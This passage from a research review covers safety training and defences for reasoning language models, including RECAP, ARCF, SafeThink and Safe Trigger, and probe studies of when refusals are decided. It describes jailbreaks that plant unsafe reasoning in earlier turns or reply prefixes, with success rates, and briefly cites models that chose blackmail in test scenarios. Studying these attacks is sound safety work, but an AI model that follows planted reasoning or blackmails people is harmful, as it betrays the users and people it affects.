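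4. Once the store is full, new errors push out the oldest ones, so that the collection keeps up with the model.

Storing bad openings makes better use of rare failures. In ordinary training, a bad opening that appears once in a group of 16 gives the model one attempt at recovery. If the algorithm stores and replays that opening, every output in a group starts from it, and training can compare the continuations that recover with those that don't. The algorithm doesn't store errors from replayed openings, to keep them from compounding.

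A model's own mistakes are the right practice for reasoning that drifts by itself or under a jailbreak. But an adversary who writes into the trace can insert text that the model would almost never produce, and that would therefore rarely enter the store. The supply of mistakes also shrinks as the model gets safer. RECAP's borrowed openings don't run out and resemble injected reasoning more closely, but they don't obviously replace the model's own mistakes.

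### Unsafe reasoning in earlier turns

Bad reasoning can also appear in the conversation history. In *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure*, Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu (2026) added earlier turns in which the assistant appeared to reason its way to harmful answers, then made a new harmful request. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the safest of the 32 models in Li and colleagues' ranking, gave no harmful answers when it saw the requests alone. After 16 such turns, it gave harmful answers to 78.75% of them. When the added turns contained harmful answers but no reasoning, it gave no harmful answers. The attack works only where someone can write reasoning into past replies, which open-weight models allow but many commercial services don't.

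Zhou and colleagues responded with a training method called ARCF, which applies the idea behind RECAP to the prompt. They used 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, and added four earlier turns to half of them. These turns show unsafe reasoning and compliance before a harmful prompt, and overcautious reasoning and refusals before a harmless one. The goal is still a safe response to the harmful request and a helpful one to the harmless request. The fine-tuning loss is −log P(y | C, x), where C is the added conversation, x the current request and y the target trace and answer. Because C appears only as context, the model doesn't learn to write the bad turns.

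The method works with both fine-tuning and GRPO, so it allows a direct comparison between imitation and reward. The table shows results with 16 added turns, four times as many as in training. "Safe" is the percentage of harmful requests that got a safe final answer after unsafe turns. "Helpful" is the percentage of harmless requests that the model didn't refuse after overcautious turns. All three models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

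| Training | Llama 8B, safe | Qwen3 8B, safe | Qwen 14B, safe | Llama 8B, helpful | Qwen3 8B, helpful | Qwen 14B, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.75 | 11.00 | 6.50 | 89.00 | 23.40 | 60.80 |
| STAR-1 fine-tuning | 16.50 | 46.50 | 13.50 | 14.60 | 18.20 | 44.40 |
| + ARCF | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 23.20 | 21.00 | 39.20 |
| Fine-tuning, mixed prompts | 10.00 | 10.25 | 10.75 | 66.60 | 46.60 | 73.80 |
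| + ARCF | 78.50 | 90.00 | 56.75 | 93.20 | 87.40 | 92.20 |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 86.00 | 88.75 | 19.50 | 55.60 | 28.80 | 62.20 |
| + ARCF | 99.25 | 97.50 | 99.75 | 85.40 | 83.80 | 86.80 |

Safety improved most in the 14-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 19.50% with GRPO alone to 99.75% with ARCF. The two smaller models had less room to improve, because GRPO alone had already brought them above 85%. Helpfulness rose more evenly, with ARCF scoring 25 to 55 points higher than GRPO in all three models. However, these results only cover the condition that ARCF trained for. Zhou and colleagues tested on new requests, but they built the training and test conversations in the same way, with the same 70-billion-parameter model writing the bad reasoning.

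Fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone reached a perfect safety score with ARCF, but the models then refused most harmless requests, much as RealSafe-R1 did. With a mixture of prompts, training with a reward made all three models safer than training by imitation did, by 43 points for the largest model, but imitation left the models slightly more helpful.

Adding turns to about half of the training prompts again worked best. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student trained with GRPO, adding them to every prompt raised the safety score under attack from 97.50% to 100%, but the share of XSTest's safe prompts that it answered fell from 90.00% to 71.78%. Adding more turns per example had diminishing returns. Using eight turns instead of four raised the safety score to 99.25% and increased the compute for each pass through the data from 4.85 to 5.42 GPU-hours.

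A safe final answer didn't always mean that the model had recovered in its reasoning. After GRPO with ARCF, 99.25% of the Llama student's answers were safe under the 16-turn attack, but only 56.75% of its traces were, compared with 98.50% of the 14-billion-parameter model's traces. In many cases, the student must have written something unsafe in its trace and recovered only in its answer.

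## The case for stepping in while the model is reasoning

A developer can watch the reasoning trace as the model writes it and interrupt when it goes wrong, instead of preparing the model for bad reasoning in advance. Supporters believe that a model's knowledge of safety survives reasoning training, but that the model often fails to use it before committing to help. If they are right, a well-timed reminder could make the model safe again without retraining. Yong and Bach's results fit this view, since the models in their study complied with requests they could correctly label as unsafe.

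### SafeThink

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues propose a method called SafeThink in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026, presented at ICML). They studied reasoning models that accept images as well as text. One of these, R1-Onevision, is a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. On Hades, a test that pairs harmful instructions with images, attacks succeeded 19.13% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.07% against R1-Onevision.

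Ghosal and colleagues suspected that after a jailbreak, the reasoning models could still continue safely but were very unlikely to do so. To test this, they stopped three models partway through their reasoning, sampled up to 20 candidates for the next step and kept the one that a safety classifier rated safest. Even the best of 20 fell short of the safety threshold. When they inserted a short safety reminder before the step, sampling two candidates was enough to find one that met the threshold.

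The classifier picked the best candidate in both conditions, so the reminder must have made the difference. If each try has a 1% chance of producing a safe next step, for example, 20 tries will produce at least one only 18% of the time. If a reminder raises that chance to 70%, two tries will produce at least one 91% of the time.

SafeThink applies this during generation:

1. The model writes one step of its reasoning.
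2. A safety reward model, in most experiments Llama-Guard 3, reads the request and the trace so far and gives a score from −1 to 1.
3. If the score is at or above a threshold, normally 0, the step stays and the model continues.
4. If the score is lower, the system rejects the step, adds a three-word reminder to think safely, and samples three new candidates for the step.
5. When the trace is finished, the model writes its answer from the corrected version.

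The reminder should make a safe step likely without disturbing the model's reasoning more than necessary. Let x be the request, r the trace so far, z the next step and s the reminder. The ideal s minimises

KL( P(z | x, r, s) ‖ P(z | x, r) ), subject to Pr[ score(z) ≥ τ ] ≥ ρ,

where τ is the threshold and ρ is the required probability of a safe step. Ghosal and colleagues call this "satisficing", which means meeting a standard instead of maximising safety at any cost.

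The researchers used GPT-4 to generate short phrases from unsafe traces, then compared the phrases before the main experiments. Phrases that mentioned safety raised the scores above the threshold, but general instructions to think again did not. Yang and colleagues had likewise found that a general instruction to think again restored only part of a model's accuracy after an unhelpful thought. SafeThink uses one fixed phrase, so it doesn't repeat the search for each request.

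### Results and the first few steps

The researchers tested six open models on four benchmarks. JailbreakV-28K combines disguised text requests with images, while Hades, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench put harmful content in the images themselves. Each model answered every request three times, and the attack counted as successful if GPT-4 found harmful content in any of the three traces or answers. They measured reasoning ability with MathVista, a set of math problems with images. The table shows averages across models.

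| Defence | Attack success (%) | MathVista accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.01 | 63.51 |
| Empty reasoning trace | 31.09 | 54.41 |
| Very short reasoning trace | 31.78 | 52.98 |
| Fixed safety sentence at the start | 31.75 | 60.86 |
| SafeThink | 5.30 | 63.46 |

On Hades, the attack success rate fell from 69.07% to 5.65% for R1-Onevision. On JailbreakV-28K, it fell from 63.33% to 5.74% for LlamaV-o1, but only from 50.62% to 10.36% for R1-Onevision.

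SafeThink did far better than adding a safety sentence to the start of every trace. In the examples Ghosal and colleagues published, a model could begin by promising to consider safety and then work out how to comply with the request anyway. Timing may explain part of SafeThink's advantage, but it also discards unsafe steps and samples replacements, which a fixed opening can't do.

To find out how long the system has to keep intervening, the researchers tested three model-benchmark pairs with reminders allowed only in the first m steps of the trace. As m increased, attack success dropped steeply and levelled off by m = 3, often by m = 2. They conclude that early steps set the plan and later steps only elaborate on it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* similarly finds that the outcome rarely changes after about the first fifth of a trace.

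These tests don't show that a developer can stop monitoring after three steps, because the misleading requests tended to send the reasoning wrong at the start. Zhu and colleagues altered traces so that they turned towards compliance partway through, and a monitor that had already shut down would miss such a turn.

The results support the idea that reasoning models keep some ability to behave safely, because a few words bring it out. But SafeThink also adds judgement from outside the model. R1-Onevision with SafeThink was safer on Hades than Qwen2.5-VL had been before reasoning training, so the method did more than restore the safety lost in that training.

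### Teaching the model to do its own check

Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) start from a similar observation in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;* but use the model's own judgement. They showed the model each request it had answered harmfully, along with its reasoning trace, and asked it to assess the safety risks. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 identified the risk in 81.97% of its failures on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, and 44.79% on WildJailbreak. The researchers call this ability latent safety awareness.

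The evidence is weaker than it looks from the highest scores. Qwen3-8B identified the risk in 100% of its failures on XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it had failed on only one of the 200. The test also used only requests that had led to harm, so a model that flagged a risk every time would get a perfect score. On disguised requests, where help is most needed, the Llama student missed more than half of the risks.

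Unlike SafeThink, Safe Trigger requires training. The model learns to write a short safety check between its reasoning trace and its answer when a request looks risky. In this check, the model reconsiders the request, assesses whether its reasoning took the danger into account, and writes guidance for the answer.

The fine-tuning set has 30,000 examples, split equally among ordinary requests, openly harmful ones and jailbreaks. The model being trained writes all the responses. For a risky request, the researchers prompt the model to review its reasoning, then add the resulting check and new answer to its original trace. Ordinary requests have no check, so the model learns when to leave it out. Because the original traces can contain mistakes, this training resembles the recovery methods that start from flawed reasoning.

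Preference tuning follows, on up to 20,000 further jailbreak prompts with four sampled responses each. The researchers rank the responses with

R = F × C × (T + Q + wₐ) + F × (1 − C) × w_b + (1 − F) × C × w_c,

where every capital letter on the right is 0 or 1. F is 1 if the answer is safe, C if the response contains a check, T if the trace gives enough attention to safety, and Q if the check is thorough. The weights satisfy wₐ > w_b > w_c. A safe answer with a check therefore ranks highest, followed by a safe answer without one. An unsafe answer with a check still ranks above an unsafe answer without one, so some pairs could reward the model for writing a check that fails.

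The table shows results after both stages, as percentages. Lower is better throughout.

| Model | AdvBench attack success, before | After | WildJailbreak attack success, before | After | XSTest over-refusal, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 student, Llama 8B | 35.19 | 4.42 | 49.90 | 17.75 | 4.00 | 2.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, Llama 70B | 26.15 | 0.58 | 32.45 | 1.45 | 5.20 | 6.80 |
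| Qwen3-8B | 1.92 | 0.38 | 42.80 | 23.20 | 3.20 | 2.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.85 | 1.73 | 35.40 | 27.10 | 1.60 | 3.20 |

The 70-billion-parameter student improved greatly, but more than a quarter of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked on Qwen3-32B. The training prompts also included many from WildJailbreak, which may make those results look better than they are. Stronger evidence comes from an attack that fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. It succeeded 8% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter student after Safe Trigger, compared with 54% after STAR-1.

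Over-refusal barely changed on average. The average score on three tests of science questions, reading and common sense fell from 0.7654 before training to 0.7637 after. Miao and colleagues did not include competition mathematics or programming in these tests, so the effect on harder reasoning is less certain.

### Errors, costs and the off switch

SafeThink can only catch what its scoring model detects. To test whether a response only has to pass a threshold or should score as high as possible, Ghosal and colleagues generated 20 responses to each of 500 jailbreak prompts and compared Llama-Guard's scores with GPT-4's verdicts. About 90% of the responses that scored above 0 were safe, and those with higher scores were no safer. Raising the threshold therefore wouldn't remove most of the remaining errors, and it would also reduce accuracy. In a separate comparison of five thresholds, from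 which the researchers chose 0, R1-Onevision's accuracy on MathVista fell from 65.0% to 61.4% at the highest threshold, 0.3.

Replacing Llama-Guard with a classifier from Alibaba gave similar results, so SafeThink doesn't depend on one scoring model. An adversary could still look for harmful reasoning that the classifier accepts. The benchmarks can't measure that risk, because their attacks predate SafeThink. MathVista is also a poor test of over-refusal, since math problems seldom resemble dangerous requests.

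In the reported tests, SafeThink added only 1% to 7% to the average response time of five models. But those tests used 100 jailbreak prompts, where a short refusal often replaces a long harmful answer and saves time. On harmless problems, the model still writes its full trace, and the classifier has to score every step.

A classifier that reprocesses the whole trace after each step processes L × T × (T + 1) / 2 tokens of reasoning for T steps of L tokens each. For 50 steps of 100 tokens, that is 127,500 tokens, although the trace contains only 5,000. Storing earlier calculations can avoid much of this work, but the operator still has to run a second model. Safe Trigger uses no second model, and it left the length of responses to harmless requests almost unchanged. Pathmanathan and Huang's method takes more computation than either, because it generates eight full responses and then chooses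 among them by their resemblance to the base model.

Neither team tested injected reasoning. SafeThink's classifier scores the trace regardless of who wrote it, so it might well detect an unsafe insertion. However, SafeThink can reject only the steps that the model proposes. If the inserted text stays in the trace, it could keep the score low even after the model has returned to safe reasoning, and SafeThink would keep interrupting sound reasoning. Safe Trigger has the model write a check after the trace, which gives the model a chance to recover in its answer, but the contents of the trace still influence that check.

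People who run an open-weight model can also leave out SafeThink, since it is a separate program. Safe Trigger is harder to remove because it is trained into the weights, but someone who controls the model's text can prevent the check from appearing, and further training could erase it. Checks during generation are therefore most useful to a company that hosts its own model and wants protection from its users or from the material they upload.

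### Keeping users out of the trace

Such a company can counter injected reasoning more simply by refusing any request that supplies part of the model's output. Only some providers currently do this.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that supplies the start of the model's reply returns an error, and developers should put their instructions in the system prompt instead. An older Anthropic guide recommended the practice for controlling the format of replies, though it did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before answering. The restriction goes back at least to Claude 4.6, according to Agno's software release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

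Anthropic also limits what developers can do with reasoning from earlier turns. Its interface returns this reasoning as encrypted blocks, which developers send back with each new message so that Claude can refer to them. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface now returns an error if the system prompt, tools or messages before a block have changed. This rule applies to every account using Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For four other models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

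Anthropic introduced the check to prevent distillation, because users had found that editing a conversation could make Claude print its hidden reasoning. Any protection against planted reasoning is a side effect, and it is limited because developers can still change the visible text of earlier turns if they choose to have the affected blocks removed.

DeepSeek is more permissive. Its *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* describes an interface in which the developer writes the start of the reply and the model completes it. In the example, the developer begins a chat model's visible reply, not a reasoning trace, so that the model answers with Python code and no explanation. Documentation for a software library on pkg.go.dev, published in September 2026, still lists prefix completion as a separate beta feature. Spring AI's *Class DeepSeekAssistantMessage*, part of another library, can hold both reasoning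 text and a prefix marker, but that doesn't establish that DeepSeek's servers accept reasoning as a prefix.

Closing the interface doesn't protect open-weight models, because their users run the software that assembles the text. It also doesn't block unsafe text that arrives through tools. A model that browses the web has to read the pages it fetches, and a provider can't reject them all without making the tool useless. Closing the interface also doesn't help with disguised requests or reasoning that drifts without an adversary.

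### Does filtering only hide the weakness?

Zhou and colleagues, who developed ARCF to train models against unsafe reasoning in earlier turns, argue that filtering out such reasoning is not enough. They write that filtering may reduce exposure in some products, but the model remains just as easy to mislead, and nobody can enforce a filter on open models.

Measurements inside the models support this. A model normally represents harmful and harmless requests with clearly different vectors. When the researchers added earlier turns with unsafe reasoning, the two kinds of vector became more alike, which could lead the model to treat a harmful request as acceptable. After ARCF training, the added turns still shifted the vectors, but the two kinds stayed further apart. A filter doesn't change the vectors, so the model has no protection if unsafe reasoning gets past the filter.

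The best counterargument comes from the same study, whose attack needs an interface that accepts reasoning in past replies. When Zhou and colleagues added 16 turns containing both reasoning and harmful answers, the four models they tested gave harmful answers to an average of 81.13% of harmful requests. When the turns contained the harmful answers but no reasoning, the average was 17.51%, below the 23.00% for requests with no added turns. Removing old reasoning therefore eliminated the whole increase in harmful answers from this attack, with no training.

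The filter worked less well in other cases. Overcautious turns raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.45% to 24.95% even with their reasoning removed, and to 40.70% with it included. An adversary can also put the unsafe examples and their reasoning in the current message, which a filter on past replies wouldn't check. This raised the average rate of harmful answers only to 29.06%, but for the Llama student of DeepSeek-R1 the rate rose from 40.75% to 64.50%. That is about as high as with the original attack, so the filter would have done little to protect that model from an adversary who switched methods.

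A hosting company has good reason to filter out attempts to write into the reasoning trace, even though Zhou and colleagues are right that a filter doesn't repair the model. An adversary who can't write into the trace has to use a method that usually works less well, and ordinary users lose little beyond some control over the format of replies. Training is still necessary for open-weight models and for text that a provider has to let in. When a provider can do both, the filter also gives some protection against bad reasoning that the training didn't cover.

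## Does the written reasoning decide whether a model refuses?

Imitating safe traces, rewarding them and interrupting unsafe ones all assume that the trace affects whether the model refuses. If it does, fixing the trace also fixes the answer. But the prompt may already determine whether the model refuses before it writes the trace, in which case a safer trace might not change the answer. Refusal might also fail between the end of the trace and the start of the answer, so a model could learn to write flawless traces and still comply with a harmful request.

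### Probes, resampling and interventions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. If h is the vector that represents one token at one layer, the probe calculates

P(refusal | h) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ is the logistic function. Researchers fit the numbers w and b to examples whose outcome they know, then test the probe on new ones. A successful probe shows that h contains information that predicts refusal. It doesn't show that the model uses this information.

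A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may instead be detecting the next few words. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed it just before it first named a wrong candidate. The probes identified the candidate it was about to name 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. But in another model, with a different task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate. Han and colleagues also warn that a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent.

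In resampling, researchers keep the prompt and part of the trace, have the model write the rest many times, and compare the outcomes. If the answers vary when the model resumes just before a certain sentence but agree when it resumes just after, that sentence made a difference. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that one trace is never enough to support such a claim, because the model could have written many others. Resampling tests whether the text of the trace affects the outcome, but it reveals little about prompts on which the outcome never varies.

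Researchers can also intervene inside the model, for example by switching off some attention heads. If the model then refuses more or less often, those heads affect refusal, though they may have other functions too, and the rest of the model may partly compensate for their loss.

### Is the outcome settled before the reasoning starts?

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* provides the strongest evidence on whether the written reasoning decides refusal. It covers Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers used 2,500 difficult harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones, most of which resemble harmful requests. For each model, they trained probes on the final-layer vector for the first token of the trace to predict whether the answer would be a refusal.

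The probes had an AUROC of 0.84–0.95, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one. With a fixed cut-off, the probes classified 76–88% of cases correctly, weighting refusals and answers equally. A classifier that saw only the first token's text did little better than chance, so the information came from the model's internal state. The signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

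The trace could still matter, because a probe can do well just by detecting which prompts a model usually refuses. Suppose the trace decides the outcome for a share m of prompts, with either result equally likely, and the probe is right about all the others. Its accuracy would be 1 − m/2, so 88% accuracy is compatible with the trace deciding the outcome for 24% of prompts. The probe also can't distinguish between two traces for the same prompt that begin with the same token, since the vector is identical in both.

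Turning the reasoning off is a more direct test. The same researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt with thinking and 32 without it. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. None of the four got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

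Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found the same tendency in four Qwen3 models. GPT-4.1 judged the responses to harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Harmful responses, thinking on | Harmful responses, thinking off | Mathematics accuracy, thinking on | Mathematics accuracy, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.94 | 15.39 | 35.09 | 8.33 |
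| Qwen3-8B | 15.72 | 9.76 | 43.14 | 15.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.12 | 7.63 | 42.86 | 11.67 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.10 | 7.41 | 42.11 | 41.67 |

Qwen3-32B gave three times as many harmful responses with thinking on as with it off, although its weights were the same. This suggests that the reasoning trace can affect whether a model refuses, so the outcome isn't always settled by the end of the prompt. Turning thinking on also slightly changes the text the model reads, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. According to Yan and colleagues, the models often focused on how to carry out the request without considering whether they should.

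The kind of reasoning matters too. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, the rate of harmful responses rose by about five percentage points on average. Training on the same problems with a copying task instead of reasoning left the rate almost unchanged. They also had GPT-4o-mini edit a set of longer solutions to use for training. Solutions edited to take shortcuts, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first guess, increased harmful responses in all eight models. Solutions edited to remove the shortcuts decreased them in five of the eight. This is evidence that habits of reasoning affect refusal, but because the training changed the weights, the results don't show that any particular trace caused a harmful answer.

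### What changes while the model writes

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much a model's answer depends on which trace it happens to write. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, they sampled five traces, then five answers from each trace. They scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). They then compared the standard deviation over all the answers to a prompt with the average standard deviation among answers that shared a trace.

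| Model | Mean compliance score | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 student, Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace roughly halved the spread for the two DeepSeek-R1 students and nearly eliminated it for GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained by deliberative alignment. However, small groups tend to have smaller standard deviations. If one answer out of 25 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is 0.196 over all 25 but averages 0.08 over the five groups of five, even if the trace did not affect the scores. Part of the fall for the first three models could therefore be an artefact of group size, but the 93% fall for GPT-OSS-20B is too large for group size alone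 to explain.

Individual prompts give clearer evidence. On one prompt, the Llama student wrote three traces that led to refusals in all ten further samples and two that led to full compliance in all ten. The prompt and weights were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the traces.

Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled ten continuations after each sentence of the trace to find where such outcomes are decided. They used 32 prompts of this kind for the Llama student and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B. For the Llama student, the first sentence often decided the outcome, and two openings with almost the same meaning could produce average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The openings had broadly similar effects on the Qwen student, which learned from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually over the trace.

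That contrast might reflect a benefit of deliberative alignment. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a student model the form of deliberation without its full function. But GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and comes from a different developer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. The researchers also chose the prompts because the trace appeared to decide the outcome, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such prompts are.

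*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tests a broader selection of prompts and finds that the decision to refuse shifts much less. The researchers cut reasoning traces off at various points and sampled eight answers from each shortened trace. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of the eight answers that were refusals. This is 0 when all eight agree, 0.44 when one differs and 1 when they split evenly. Average disagreement was already below 0.2 when only the first fifth of the trace was kept.

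This result doesn't show that the trace is irrelevant, because the first fifth is part of the trace. If the models had to answer straight from the shortened trace, as in the study's tests of thinking length, later reasoning could also still change the answer. A model could comply in all eight answers after the first fifth and refuse in all eight after the whole trace.

The researchers also tested whether apparent changes of mind within a trace affected the answer. Three language models labelled the sentences in traces for 500 prompts as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. For each switch, the researchers sampled 100 answers from the text before it and 100 from the text after it. The two sets of answers showed no statistically significant difference for 71–92% of switches, and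 about three quarters of switches happened when at least 95% of answers already agreed. When a switch did have an effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction of the switch. Such switches were uncommon, occurring 0.09 to 0.19 times per trace.

### Does refusal fail at the end of the trace?

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, locate the failure much later in the reasoning. They trained a linear probe on 256 examples to distinguish refusals of openly harmful requests from ordinary answers to harmless ones, and it was over 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it to every token in the traces of several reasoning models, including models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

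In the poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose as the model read and reasoned about a harmful request, then stayed high for most of the trace. It fell sharply over the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning. In better-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, it fell little or not at all. Yin and colleagues conclude that the poorly aligned models are set to refuse until something suppresses the refusal just before the answer.

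There is some causal evidence for this. The researchers estimated how much each attention head raised or lowered the refusal score at the point of collapse, and found a few that lowered it strongly. Switching off 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%. Shortening the reasoning also made the collapse smaller and refusals more common, which agrees with the Qwen3 results.

But the high scores in the middle of the trace may measure harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse. All the refusals in the probe's training data came from harmful requests and all the ordinary answers from harmless ones, so the probe could have learned to detect either. Yan and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal separately in Qwen3-4B. The model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests stayed distinct throughout, but during the reasoning, the states that preceded refusals overlapped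 with those that preceded compliance. The plateau that Yin and colleagues found looks more like the signal for harm than the one for refusal.

A small experiment with a medical model supports the same distinction. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports on 14 requests that the model refused. While reading them, the model showed signs of concern about safety for 11 but signs of refusal for only 5. Once it was writing, it showed signs of refusal for all 14. In six other cases, the model showed the same concerns but complied, and signs of refusal never appeared.

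Another problem is that Yin and colleagues trained the probe on the last token of each sequence, then applied it throughout the trace. At the end of a trace, the model is about to begin its answer, so a final-layer vector will contain information about whether the next words are a refusal. The collapse might therefore be the point where this probe can first detect the outcome, even if earlier text had already determined it. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a similar jump in a model that chooses whether to act or abstain. Until three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the model's internal state predicted the choice no better than the text alone did, with an AUROC of 0.64–0.68. At the end, the AUROC reached 0.976.

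Yin and colleagues also used the size of the collapse to choose training data. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest collapses, out of about 40,000, reduced attack success on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0% for the Llama student and from 31.2% to 3.0% for the Qwen student. The full dataset did slightly better, at 2.5% and 1.0%. The collapse is therefore a useful guide for picking examples, but the main comparison doesn't include 700 examples chosen at random. STAR-1 showed that 1,000 well-made examples can be enough for safety training without any probe.

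### How far the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of prompts, so both findings can be true of the same model. The study that finds gradual change and the one that finds the outcome mostly fixed after a fifth of the trace both tested GPT-OSS-20B. The first found gradual change on 32 prompts selected for having mixed outcomes, while the second averaged over thousands of prompts, most of which probably get the same response every time.

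The claim of a late collapse is harder to reconcile with the other results. Yamaguchi and colleagues found prompts on which the Llama student's first sentence determined whether it refused, while Yin and colleagues describe poorly aligned models of this kind as intending to refuse until the last few tokens. The two groups used different prompts, so their findings may not conflict. But if the early sentence generally decides, the models can't still have intended to refuse near the end, and recognition of harm better explains the plateau.

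*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* compared the distance between the average vectors for refused and answered prompts with the spread within each group. The groups were well separated at the start of the trace, much less so in the middle, and well separated again at the end. The same pattern appeared in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. If a strong intention to refuse had lasted through the middle, the groups should have stayed apart, unless that intention was also present for the answered prompts.

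The most plausible account is that the prompt decides most cases by making one kind of trace and answer very likely. The early part of the trace decides many of the remaining cases, and later reasoning occasionally changes the result. These proportions vary by model. Reasoning also makes some models more compliant overall, so the trace can affect safety even if it contains little real deliberation.

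### What training on traces changes

Training on traces can still change how often a model refuses, but it may not make the model deliberate more. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tests this with six training methods, including STAR-1 and RAPO. On the paper's difficult prompts, STAR-1 reduced attack success for Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 41.0% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 45.5%. RAPO reduced attack success to 34.7% and raised over-refusal to 35.0%. None of the six methods consistently increased the number of switches that affected the answer.

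Training on STAR-1 had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B. Attack success rose from 26.5% to 71.7%, and over-refusal fell from 44.9% to 14.8%. Learning to imitate another model's short safety traces may have undone some of OpenAI's earlier safety training. Traces that help a weakly aligned model may therefore not help one that has been trained better.

Adding safety reminders to the trace during generation produced a similar trade-off. A short safety sentence at the start cut attack success for Olmo-3-7B-Think from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.1%. The reminder affected whether the model refused, but the model also became less likely to switch between refusing and complying later in its reasoning.

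### Traces from outside and traces the model writes

Peng and colleagues' trace-swapping experiment showed that starting a model's reasoning with the opening of another model's reasoning can greatly change how safe the answers are. This is compatible with the finding that most outcomes are predictable before the model starts to reason, because a model writing its own reasoning almost always writes the same kind for a given prompt.

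Let t be the share of a model's traces that lean towards compliance, pᵤ the chance of a harmful answer after such a trace, and pₛ the chance after any other trace. The variance in outcomes that comes from the choice of trace is

t(1 − t)(pᵤ − pₛ)².

If the trace completely determines the answer, then pᵤ = 1 and pₛ = 0. The variance is 0.25 when t is 50%, but only about 0.02 when t is 2%. The second case is like the hypothetical model introduced at the start, which an adversary could defeat every time even though a probe could predict almost all of its ordinary outcomes from the prompt.

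This explanation doesn't require models to treat outside text differently from their own, and they can't if the tokens are identical. But outside text may differ from the model's own in style, content or fit with what came before, and experiments have produced conflicting results about the effect of those differences.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct mathematical working that ended with a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 63–100% of the time. When they wrote their own solutions, fewer than 5% of final answers were determined early, so the steps seemed to matter. A finished trace may therefore influence a model mainly through its stated conclusion. However, the rate of adopting the wrong answer fell to 30% in a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% in a 32-billion-parameter one. By contrast, Peng and colleagues'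 32-billion-parameter student lost the most safety when it continued from unsafe reasoning.

Macar and colleagues found that outside text had less influence than text the model generated itself at that point in the trace. They studied scenarios in which four reasoning models sometimes chose blackmail, and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the traces. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other models had little effect on the final decision. Sentences that the same model generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Sentences that the model had written in a different context also did little, so how well a sentence fits the surrounding reasoning may matter more than who wrote it. One inserted sentence is also easier to ignore than the hundreds of words that Peng and colleagues used.

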